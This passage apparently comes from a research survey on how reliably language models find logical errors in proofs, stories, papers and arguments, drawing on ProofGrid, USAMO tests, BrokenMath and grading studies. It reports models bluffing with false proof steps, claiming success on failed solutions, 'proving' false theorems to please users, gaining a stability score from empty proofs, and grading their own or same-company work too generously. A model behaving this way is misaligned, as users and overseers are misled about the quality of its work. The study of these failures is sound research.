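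| Model | Logical errors per line | Proofs with a self-recognised error (of 300) | Average difficulty rating | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0355 | 161 (54%) | 1.67 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0401 | 160 (53%) | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0204 | 122 (41%) | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.0250 | 114 (38%) | 1.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0324 | 91 (30%) | 1.73 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.0139 | 82 (27%) | 1.71 | 0.52 |
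| o3 | 0.0312 | 79 (26%) | 1.20 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0252 | 61 (20%) | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0092 | 58 (19%) | 1.74 | 0.62 |

Of GPT-5.2's 300 proofs, 58 (19%) conflict with its own judgments. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the share at nearly 40% because they read the model's index of 0.62 as a probability, which it no longer is after the logarithm is applied. Only two of the five models scoring below 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, contradict themselves in most of their proofs, though Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that all such models do.

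A model can also raise its index by not writing proofs, because an empty proof contains no steps for the model to reject later and so counts as perfectly stable. o3 has a better index than Claude Opus 4.5, but it often submitted an empty proof for hard problems or wrongly answered that the goal did not follow.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also describe a version of the index that covers only failed attempts. It does not remove this advantage, because an empty proof is also a failed attempt and weighs more once the correct proofs are left out. On that version GPT-5.2 scores 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.14, although their ordinary scores are almost the same. These scores mean that about 41% of GPT-5.2's failed attempts contained a self-recognised error, compared with about 73% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-5.2 more often failed in ways the index does not penalise, such as claiming a counterexample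 to a goal that followed.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that instability has one advantage. If a model's mistakes reflected a settled but false belief about logic, asking it again would produce the same mistake. A model can help correct an error that it recognises, for example if a user asks about the step in a fresh session.

### Checking proofs that contain a planted error

A model that can judge single steps should also be good at checking whole proofs. One proof-checking task uses 300 machine-written proofs, 95% of which have at most about 150 lines. Arkoudas and Batzoglou planted an error in 53 of them, for example by negating the conclusion of a step. A program that always answered "correct" would be right on about 82% of the proofs, so the scores on the flawed ones matter most.

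| Model | Score on all proofs | Flawed proofs: located the error | Flawed proofs: said there was an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 88% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 95% | 91% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 75% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89% | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 64% | 91% |
| o3 | 83% | 52% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72% | 17% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scores 93% overall but 75% on the flawed proofs, and GPT-5.2 scores 84% overall but 64% on the flawed proofs. Much of the gap comes from failing to locate the error. GPT-5.2 reported an error in 91% of the flawed proofs, but in more than a quarter of them it blamed the wrong step. A user who saw only the verdict would overestimate how well it checks proofs.

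False alarms, in which a model reports a flaw in a correct proof, far outnumbered missed errors on this task, partly because there were nearly five correct proofs for every flawed one. GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the correct proofs and passed 9% of the flawed ones. These rates are similar, but they amount to about 30 false alarms and 5 missed errors. DeepSeek-V3 was the extreme case, rejecting all 247 correct proofs.

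GPT-5.2 reported an error in roughly 78 proofs but pointed to a real one in only about 34 of them. In the other 44 or so, a user who acted on the report would have tried to fix a correct step.

The basic checking task has equal numbers of correct and flawed proofs. On this task, the pattern reversed for the strongest models, which missed more errors than they falsely reported. Whether a model is too strict or too lenient depends on the model and the mix of proofs, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

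A model's explanation sometimes shows that it was wrong to reject a proof. Weaker models often abandoned a mistaken objection while explaining it. GPT-4.1 reported an error in one correct proof, then concluded that the proof was correct. Grok-4, a stronger model, once did this for a full page, using "wait" ten times. DeepSeek-V3's descriptions of errors averaged 281 characters when they were right and 424 when it had wrongly rejected a proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest using length as an easily checked warning sign, though the difference was statistically reliable for only some of the models.

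Even the models best at checking proofs did poorly on very long ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave four leading models 50 proofs of between 720 and 987 lines, of which 41 were correct. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at deciding whether a proof was correct, with 69% accuracy, but it would have scored 82% by calling every proof correct.

### Lapses, or no stable grasp of the rule?

One explanation for errors that models themselves recognise is that they understand the logic but lose track of details in a long output. In its invalid inference to A4, Gemini 3.1 Pro cited premise 16, "if A4 then A10". It may have cited the wrong premise, since A4 does follow from A10 and premise 15, "if not A4 then not A10". Results on the long masking problems, whose proofs run to hundreds of lines, also fit this explanation. The best model completed only 38% of these problems, even though the individual blanks are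 on average easier than those in the basic version and Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that they could make steady progress by hand.

Confusion between names explains some errors better than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro also derived a contradiction from A6 and "not A7", which do not conflict. It could have confused A6 with A7, but the explanation predicts very little if every wrong step counts as some kind of confusion.

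Another possibility is that the models have no stable grasp of some rules. The best evidence is that they apply the same rule inconsistently when checking proofs. Under one NDL rule, "p or q" and the opposite of one side together imply the other side. According to the prompt, A and "not A" are opposites of each other. GPT-5.2 rejected a correct step on the grounds that "not B" was not the opposite of "not not B", but in another proof it accepted C as the opposite of "not C", which is the same pattern. GPT-5 likewise objected to a skipped double negation in one proof and accepted it in another.

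Length probably doesn't explain these reversals, because most of the proofs were short. But the reversals involve keeping track of an unfamiliar notation, and GPT-5.2 can almost certainly infer "it isn't raining" from "it isn't raining or it isn't cold" and "it's cold". They are therefore better evidence about whether it applies a stipulated rule consistently than about how well it understands logic.

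The clustering of errors also suggests a more speculative explanation. A model that can't find a proof may write whatever step would get it to the goal. A proof by contradiction needs a contradiction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote several false ones. If this is right, errors that the model itself recognises are closer to bluffing than to slips, and they should be most common on problems it can't solve.

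The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and different errors may have different causes. Showing a model one of its own wrong steps with the whole proof around it would help. The checking task comes close but uses planted errors in proofs the models did not write. Gemini 3.1 Pro located 88% of those and GPT-5.2 located 64%, whereas both rejected 100% of their own wrong steps in isolation. This suggests the surrounding proof makes an error harder to see, but finding one bad line among dozens is also harder than judging a line that someone has already picked out.

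### From letters to prose

ProofGrid's notation removes most of what makes ordinary arguments hard to assess. "Tom is thin" implies "Tom is not overweight" because of what the words mean, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou note, but if the sentences are replaced with the letters A and B, A does not imply B. Like the syllogism tests, ProofGrid also excludes shifts of meaning and support that falls short of proof, so a perfect score would not show how well a model handles any of these.

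The notation also creates difficulties that prose doesn't have. Another ProofGrid task uses a Hilbert system, a style of proof with three kinds of axiom, one rule and no temporary assumptions. Its problems are shorter on average than those in the basic writing task, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14%, compared with 99% on the basic task, and GPT-5.2 scored 39%. Hilbert proofs are notoriously awkward for people too, so a low score may reflect the proof system far more than any inability to identify what follows from the premises.

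The benchmark in *ProofGap* (2026) takes steps from solutions written in ordinary mathematical language and turns each into a formal statement for a model to prove. The model is not given the original sentence, so the benchmark does not test how well it interprets prose. The model also receives the earlier results as premises, so it can pass without being able to assemble a whole proof. Models that "know locally" but "forget globally", as Arkoudas and Batzoglou put it, could do well on this benchmark.

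A model's correct answer about a single inference in isolation is weak evidence that it will respect that inference in the middle of a long argument. ProofGrid shows this for formal proofs, where every step has a definite answer. The same probably holds for prose, since nothing about prose would obviously make models more consistent.

These error rates are already dated, because the newest models in the main comparison are from early 2026 and companies have released stronger ones since. In that comparison, GPT-5.2 made less than a quarter as many logical errors per line as GPT-5, but progress was uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far fewer flawed proofs than Gemini 3.0 Pro but had almost exactly the same error rate per line. On the 50 longest checking problems, the later GPT-5.4 scored 44% and GPT-5.2 scored 64%, although with so few problems each score has a margin of error of about 13 points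 either way.

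## Mathematical proofs in ordinary prose

Mathematicians usually write proofs in sentences rather than in a notation like NDL. They skip steps that a trained reader can supply and use words such as "clearly" and "similarly". A prose proof is therefore closer to an everyday argument than anything in ProofGrid. An expert can still usually say which step fails, but other readers may not notice the error. *K2-Horizon* (2026) points out that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

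### One omitted case

Here is a short proof that n² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every odd number n greater than 3.

1. n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1).
2. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8.
3. Any three consecutive numbers include a multiple of 3, so n − 1, n and n + 1 give us a factor of 3 as well.
4. A multiple of both 8 and 3 is a multiple of 24, so n² − 1 is a multiple of 24.

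Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 reads just as smoothly but contains an error. Its first half is true, but the multiple of 3 might be n itself, which isn't part of the product (n − 1)(n + 1). When n is 9, the product is 8 × 10 = 80, which is not a multiple of 24. A reader who tests only 5 and 7 will miss the error, because the products are 24 and 48, both multiples of 24.

The claim is true if n is a prime greater than 3, because no such prime is a multiple of 3. If someone used the same four steps to "prove" the claim for these primes, the conclusion would be true, but the proof would have a gap until the writer explained why n is not the multiple of 3.

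### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a competition for the country's best high-school mathematicians. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so the solutions could not have been in those models' training data, and added several newer models later. Each of the 11 models attempted every problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of 7.

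The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 out of a possible 42 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Even the leading models got most of their points from the two easiest problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7.0 on Problem 1 and 0.0 on three of the others.

The graders classified the first mistake in each solution. The most common was flawed logic, including unjustified leaps and misreadings of what the solution had already established. Other solutions relied on unproven assumptions or took an approach that could not work. Algebra and arithmetic were mostly sound. o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it "trivial". Many models checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it held in general.

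QwQ, a model from Alibaba, worked out that the answer to one problem was every even number, then gave its final answer as 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a clearly marked final answer, which may lead models to look for a single number even when the answer isn't one, but they did not test this explanation.

People who fail an olympiad problem typically know it, but the models almost always claimed success, so their claims don't help distinguish good proofs from bad ones. The only notable exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

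### Better proofs, and correct answers without them

The scores are now far out of date. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO. According to a post in a thread that Jiang (2025) started, *openai claiming gold medal results*, three former medalists graded the model's work, and it did not solve the sixth problem. The models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the same competition all scored below 40%.

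*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. A panel of models marked the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. The contest has only six problems, and *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that sets this small can track the field's progress but can't reliably rank models. Still, the best score on the previous year's contest was 30%, and no plausible difference in difficulty explains a gap that large.

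Research mathematics is harder. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which now includes results for GPT-5.4, human graders judged that model's proofs complete on 49% of research-level problems. The model scored 75% on the fixed-answer questions that accompany 45 of the problems. The two percentages cover different sets of problems, so their difference only roughly measures how often a correct answer lacks a complete proof. Answer scores explained about a quarter of the variation in proof scores (correlation 0.51).

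The gap between right answers and valid proofs was much wider in some earlier tests. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of its problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed a check of their steps. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored similarly on final answers but differed considerably in how often they also gave a valid proof. Human graders accepted 43% of the more than 5,000 proofs in the corpus.

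Some earlier researchers reported that this gap grows as models get larger. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that it shrinks for the best and largest models, and they think this is because those models depend less on superficial patterns.

### Proving false theorems

All these problems had correct solutions, but a user may ask a model to prove a false claim, and the request presupposes that the claim is true. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested how models respond to such requests.

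BrokenMath started with more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions. For each one, GPT-5-mini used the correct solution to write a false but plausible statement. An IMO medalist then improved the wording and discarded statements that were meaningless or too easy to refute, which left 504. In one original problem, the task is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, and in the altered version it is to prove that the polynomial has none. In other altered problems, the task is to prove that a wrong number is the answer or to give an example of something that doesn't exist.

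Petrov and colleagues sorted the replies into four kinds, which the claim about n² − 1 can illustrate. Suppose the original theorem is about primes and the altered version is about odd numbers. An ideal reply would reject the altered version, give 9 as a counterexample, and restore the theorem about primes. A second kind would prove the theorem about primes without mentioning that the question had been changed. A third would recognize that the claim was false but not find the true theorem. The fourth would "prove" the false claim, and they called only this kind sycophantic, meaning that it uncritically accepts what a user asserts. A panel of three GPT-5-mini calls classified the replies and agreed with human labels 95% of the time on a sample of 250.

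| Model | Solved the original problem | "Proved" the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 51.6% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | 46.8% | 43.4% |
| o4-mini | 43.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5% | 55.6% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 32.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.4% | 70.2% |

A model that labeled every theorem false would get 0% in the last column, so the middle column matters too. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false theorems, but DeepSeek-V3.1 did fairly well on the originals and worst on the altered versions.

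Sycophancy may be only part of the explanation. On the problems that require a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the false theorem appeared to be the model's own idea. The rate of false proofs rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points, which would be surprising if the models were mainly deferring to the user. But the user still asked for a proof, so the experiment doesn't rule out deference to the request. As with the errors in ProofGrid, many of the false proofs may be bluffs by models that can't solve the problem.

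Models did better when told to check the statement before trying to prove it. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, by 34.1 points, which would bring its rate down to about 36%. Most of the gains came from replies that proved the correct theorem without mentioning the change, so a user who didn't compare the two statements could still believe the false one. Having Qwen3-4B repeatedly check and revise its own solution reduced its rate from 55.6% to 43.1%. Additional training reduced it only to 51.0%, and choosing among 16 replies by the model's stated confidence made little difference.

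*Beyond Benchmarks* includes a successor, BrokenArXiv, with 87 false statements based on research papers from February to April 2026. The paper reports that models still frequently claim to prove false statements, although the same generation of models nearly solved the USAMO.

### Models as graders

Expert marking is slow, and a user who can't follow a proof may well ask another model to check it. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking, and had them grade the USAMO attempts. These are some of the average totals, out of 42:

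| Solutions by | Human graders | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the human graders did. o4-mini came much closer to the human marks overall but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3% more points by Petrov and colleagues' estimate.

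Models did better when they only had to decide whether a proof was correct. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) cites results from the Open Proof Corpus in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% for human graders. Models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs. In ProofGrid, models easily recognised their own wrong steps, but only after someone had singled out the step.

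More recent models still disagree with experts about how serious a flaw is. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and had experts mark the 48 results from 0 to 7. They measured agreement between graders with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

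Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gave a mark of i and the other gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that pair would occur by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the difference between the marks, a 7 against a 0 counts 49 times as heavily as a 7 against a 6.

The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. When given a reference solution and a marking scheme, no model in the main comparison reached 0.70 agreement with the experts. Users would normally ask without those aids, and in that setting the best score was 0.53. The experiment covers only six problems, and planted errors may differ from the ones that models make. *K2-Horizon* notes that inserting errors can produce ones that would not arise in practice.

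The models' marks were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. When each model marked every solution 16 times and its most frequent mark was used, Kimi K2.5's marks were on average 2.15 points too high, Qwen3.5-27B's 1.81 too high and Gemini 3 Pro's 1.38 too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were 0.62 too low. In a separate test on flawed machine-written solutions, Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode off marked 1.54 points too high when it had the reference material and 3.40 points too low when it didn't. When the models had a correct solution to compare against, they more often marked too high than too low.

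Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible mark and then judge which case was fairest. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average excess from 1.38 points to 0.34, but the method needs a reference solution.

Comparing a proof with a reference solution can cause false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model checked proofs by Claude Opus of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. Two experts reviewed the 29 proofs it had flagged and confirmed the errors in 26. The other three were correct. The checker had compared them with the longer proofs in Thomas Heath's edition, which also cover cubes, and flagged them for leaving out that case. The omission wasn't an error, because the statements Claude had to prove didn't mention cubes.

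### The October 2026 manuscripts

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a grader can compare a proof with. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published proofs for problems that often had no known solution. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes the release as 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related problems, with claimed solutions to many prominent open problems. An unreleased model produced them when OpenAI evaluated it on about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

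Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The rest were available only in prose. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors and called the manuscripts raw research data, not polished papers. In August it had published ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

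Within a day of publishing 722 papers, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributed the discoveries to an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. The share of papers withdrawn, less than half a percent, can't be used to estimate the error rate because few people could have read much of the collection in a day.

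Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that lack a Lean version. Some manuscripts are also so badly written that they are hard to assess. A mathematician writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the results, and it called at least one of the prominent ones a serious hallucination. Given how models perform as graders, that verdict is a reason to check the proof but very little evidence that it is wrong.

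A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the prose proof published with it is correct. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs, in which case the proof people are reading is not the one the computer checked.

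The most detailed expert findings since then concern a set of eleven OpenAI preprints that claim progress on central problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking system that runs on frontier models, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The report comes from OSVerify's own developers and doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but the experts' confirmation is strong evidence that the mistakes are real.

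The same work describes a manuscript that the mathematician Q. Tang wrote with AI assistance. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated the proof again.

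## Contradictions, gaps and fallacies in a given text

Most arguments that people give a language model are not proofs, and nobody has labeled their flaws. Researchers therefore insert flaws into sound texts, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou did with formal proofs, and count the flaws the model misses in the altered texts and the false alarms it raises in the originals.

### Contradictions between passages

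Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) built an early collection of this kind in *CONTRADOC*. They had GPT-4 write statements that contradicted something in a news article, story or Wikipedia entry, then added those statements to the text. In one article, a woman who gives her kidney to a stranger also gives it to a close friend. After people checked the results, the collection had 449 documents that contradict themselves and 442 that don't.

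Li and colleagues tested four models, all now obsolete, and found even the best, GPT-4, unreliable, though it could outperform people. The models were much better at spotting conflicts over facts than over feelings or opinions. For example, if a rescue team searches "worriedly" in one paragraph and "happily" in another, a reader has to judge whether both descriptions could be true.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested the newer GPT-4o on the same documents. When they sampled several answers per document and combined them, GPT-4o flagged about 79% of the contradictory documents and about 30% of the clean ones. Half the documents in the collection are contradictory, which is probably a far higher share than in ordinary use. If 10 of 100 reports contained a contradiction, a checker with these rates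 would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 27 of the 90 clean reports.

A correct "yes" is also of little use if the model points to the wrong sentence. Tan and colleagues separate the two with a simple identity:

share of contradictions located = share of flawed documents flagged × share of those in which the model names the right sentences

A model that flags 80% of flawed documents and names the right sentences in 70% of those locates 56% of the contradictions. Results improved when the sentences the model had named were deleted and the model was asked again, until it reported no more conflicts. A final call then discarded the weaker candidates.

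Stories are harder because a reader has to work out what each event implies. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) planted plot holes in fairy tales, myths and other short fiction. Their program picks a fact from the opening of a story and has a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false. It then joins the original opening to the rewritten middle and end. After human checks, they had 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, all under 1,200 words, and a second set of 200 fairy tales averaging about 2,700 words.

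| | Short stories: right verdict | Short stories: right verdict and location | Long stories: right verdict | Long stories: right verdict and location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (extended thinking) | 73% | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| o1 (medium effort) | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-4o (step by step) | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 63% | 47% | 45% | 7% |
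| Always answering "no plot hole" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| English undergraduates | 76% | 68% | – | – |

The best model matched the undergraduates on short stories, but no model did well on long ones. The o3-mini model scored 7% on the long stories, or about 14 of 200. Of the 200, 103 had no plot hole, and a model got full credit for these just by reporting none, so o3-mini passed at most about 14 of them. More reasoning did not help, since o3-mini scored 46% at low effort.

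Ahuja and colleagues examined the mistakes of some models. Several false alarms came from treating a character's bluff as a contradiction, or magic in a fairy tale as a breach of logic. In one story, a character says he will not try any suit more than once and then tries on several suits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported this as a contradiction, although he never tries the same suit twice. People rarely made such errors, so they were more often right when they reported a plot hole, but they tended to overlook details and missed more plot holes than the best models did.

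Claude 3.5 Sonnet still raised false alarms on 14% of the unaltered short stories when a second model call checked each plot hole it reported. Its overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that it caught roughly 62% of the planted plot holes. It also flagged 31% of a separate set of original fairy tales, though some of those may contain real plot holes.

### Distance, length and importance

Contradictions could be harder to find in long texts because the conflicting passages are farther apart or because there is more to compare. A text with 40 sentences has 780 pairs of sentences, while one with 160 has 12,720. The long stories in *Finding Flawed Fictions* differ from the short ones in both respects, so comparing results on the two can't distinguish between these explanations.

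Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, varied distance more directly. They studied systems that fetch several documents and give them all to a model. Most models did as well or slightly better when the two conflicting documents were far apart in the prompt. Conflicts between two documents were the easiest type to detect, and those inside a single document were the hardest, with accuracy between 0.6% and 45.6% depending on the model. This suggests that distance alone isn't the main difficulty, at least when the conflicting statements are in separate documents.

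A claim's importance to the text seems to make a larger difference. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 published AI papers. A model first mapped each paper, linking its main claims to the evidence, methods and minor details that support them. The researchers measured how minor a statement was by counting the links between it and the nearest main claim. The task was to write a peer review, and a system succeeded if at least one of its four reviews identified the contradiction.

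The best system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4 and reads each paper in three passes, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times the rate of the next best system. Part of the advantage came from the model, since a rival system improved considerably when Teo and colleagues gave it Claude Sonnet 4 too. Every system caught fewer contradictions as the altered statements became more minor. This decline doesn't show that minor contradictions are harder to notice, because a reviewer who notices one may reasonably leave it out.

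The scoring also covers only the planted contradiction, so a system isn't penalised for mistaken objections, however many it makes. In a check, the model that judged the reviews recognised only about 87% of correct detections, so the true detection rates may be somewhat higher.

Planted contradictions may also be easier to detect than real ones. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions did not flow from the surrounding sentences. When Teo and colleagues ran the same system on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, its reviews included a similar problem in 26% of cases and exactly the stated one in 16%. Most of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics and theoretical physics, and many of their errors are not contradictions, so the drop from 70% has several possible causes.

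There is a little evidence on accidental contradictions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with a human evaluator on full research papers about microbes and cancer. The models missed most of the contradictions that the evaluator found, and all of them missed an inconsistency about which types of mice the researchers had used. GPT-5 found five contradictions that the evaluator had missed, and several models reported some that did not exist. The contradictions had little effect on the papers' conclusions, so this result fits the pattern for minor details.

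### Missing conditions

A text can also go wrong by leaving something out. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested this with 4,618 definitions from an international standard. A program falsified 2,678 of them by deleting a phrase and the other 1,940 by replacing words with related but wrong ones. The models had to judge whether each original and each falsified definition was correct, and explain why.

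| Model | Rejected falsified definitions | Rejected correct definitions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 96.2% | 83.7% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 96.1% | 66.8% | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4% | 62.2% | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 77.8% | 14.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 89.6% | 67.1% | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.0% | 25.4% | 37.6 |

Most of the models scored very well in the first column, but they also rejected most of the correct definitions, often for faults that did not exist. A program that rejected every definition would score 100% in both columns, for a difference of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest difference, so by that measure it was the best at telling good definitions from bad ones, even though it missed more falsified definitions than any other model.

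Deletions were harder to spot than substitutions for every model. All six set-ups missed the same 69 falsified definitions, and 62 of those (90%) had a phrase deleted, compared with 58% of the falsified definitions overall.

Ejaz and colleagues suggest that a model can supply the missing phrase from its own knowledge and then judge the definition complete. Their best example is "standby redundancy", which the standard defines as using spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element. The falsified version ends at "until a failure occurs". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted this version. Its explanation described the spare as taking over when the *primary* element failed, but did not mention that the definition lacked this condition.

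The example is one of 78 falsified definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one of the other set-ups rejected. Ejaz and colleagues take these cases as a sign that reasoning and broad knowledge can make a model worse at catching false definitions. The cases are weak evidence for that, because the other set-ups rejected nearly everything and so would often reject a definition that the reasoning models accepted. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 caught almost the same number of falsified definitions and rejected fewer correct ones.

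Some of the deletions may also have left the definition correct. Deleting "between the user and the system" from the definition of a conversational system leaves "the interaction resembles a human dialog", which many careful readers would accept. A program chose the deletions, so models may have missed some of the 62 because there was little to find.

Evidence from a different task makes the proposed mechanism more plausible. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) had models look for statements in a summary that its source did not support. Among the errors that all the models missed, the most common type was a true statement that was absent from the source. True additions should be no harder to find than false ones if a model only compares the two texts, but a model that also draws on what it knows could easily mistake a true statement for a supported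 one.

The same thing could happen with the argument "breaking the promise harms no one, so it isn't wrong". If the unstated premise that only harmful acts are wrong seems natural, a model may supply it without saying so and report that the conclusion follows. Readers fill such gaps all the time, and usually they should, but here the user wanted to know what the argument assumes.

Models also repair false premises silently, as some did with the false theorems in BrokenMath.

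### Fallacies in a persistent argument

In conversation, a flawed argument is often an attempt to change the model's answer, rather than a text the model has been asked to inspect. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called LoFa to test how models respond to such arguments. It has 1,952 factual questions, each with about ten arguments for a wrong answer, one for each of ten fallacies. One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The correct answer is oxygen, but an argument for silicon generalises to the whole crust from sand, which is mostly silicon dioxide.

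The test has three steps. The model first answers the question, and the test continues only if the answer is right. It then sees the false claim with no argument, and the test ends if it accepts the claim. Models that pass both steps face up to three rounds of fallacious argument, with the original question repeated after each round. The score after *k* rounds is

resistance = questions with no wrong answer after *k* rounds / questions that passed the first two steps

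An answer that expresses uncertainty counts as resistance. These are the scores after three rounds, averaged over the ten fallacies, for each of the four sets of questions:

| Model | Natural Questions 1 | Natural Questions 2 | BoolQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 73% | 62% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 80% | 65% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70% | 83% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 73% | 66% | 75% |
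| GPT-4 | 71% | 91% | 91% | 84% |
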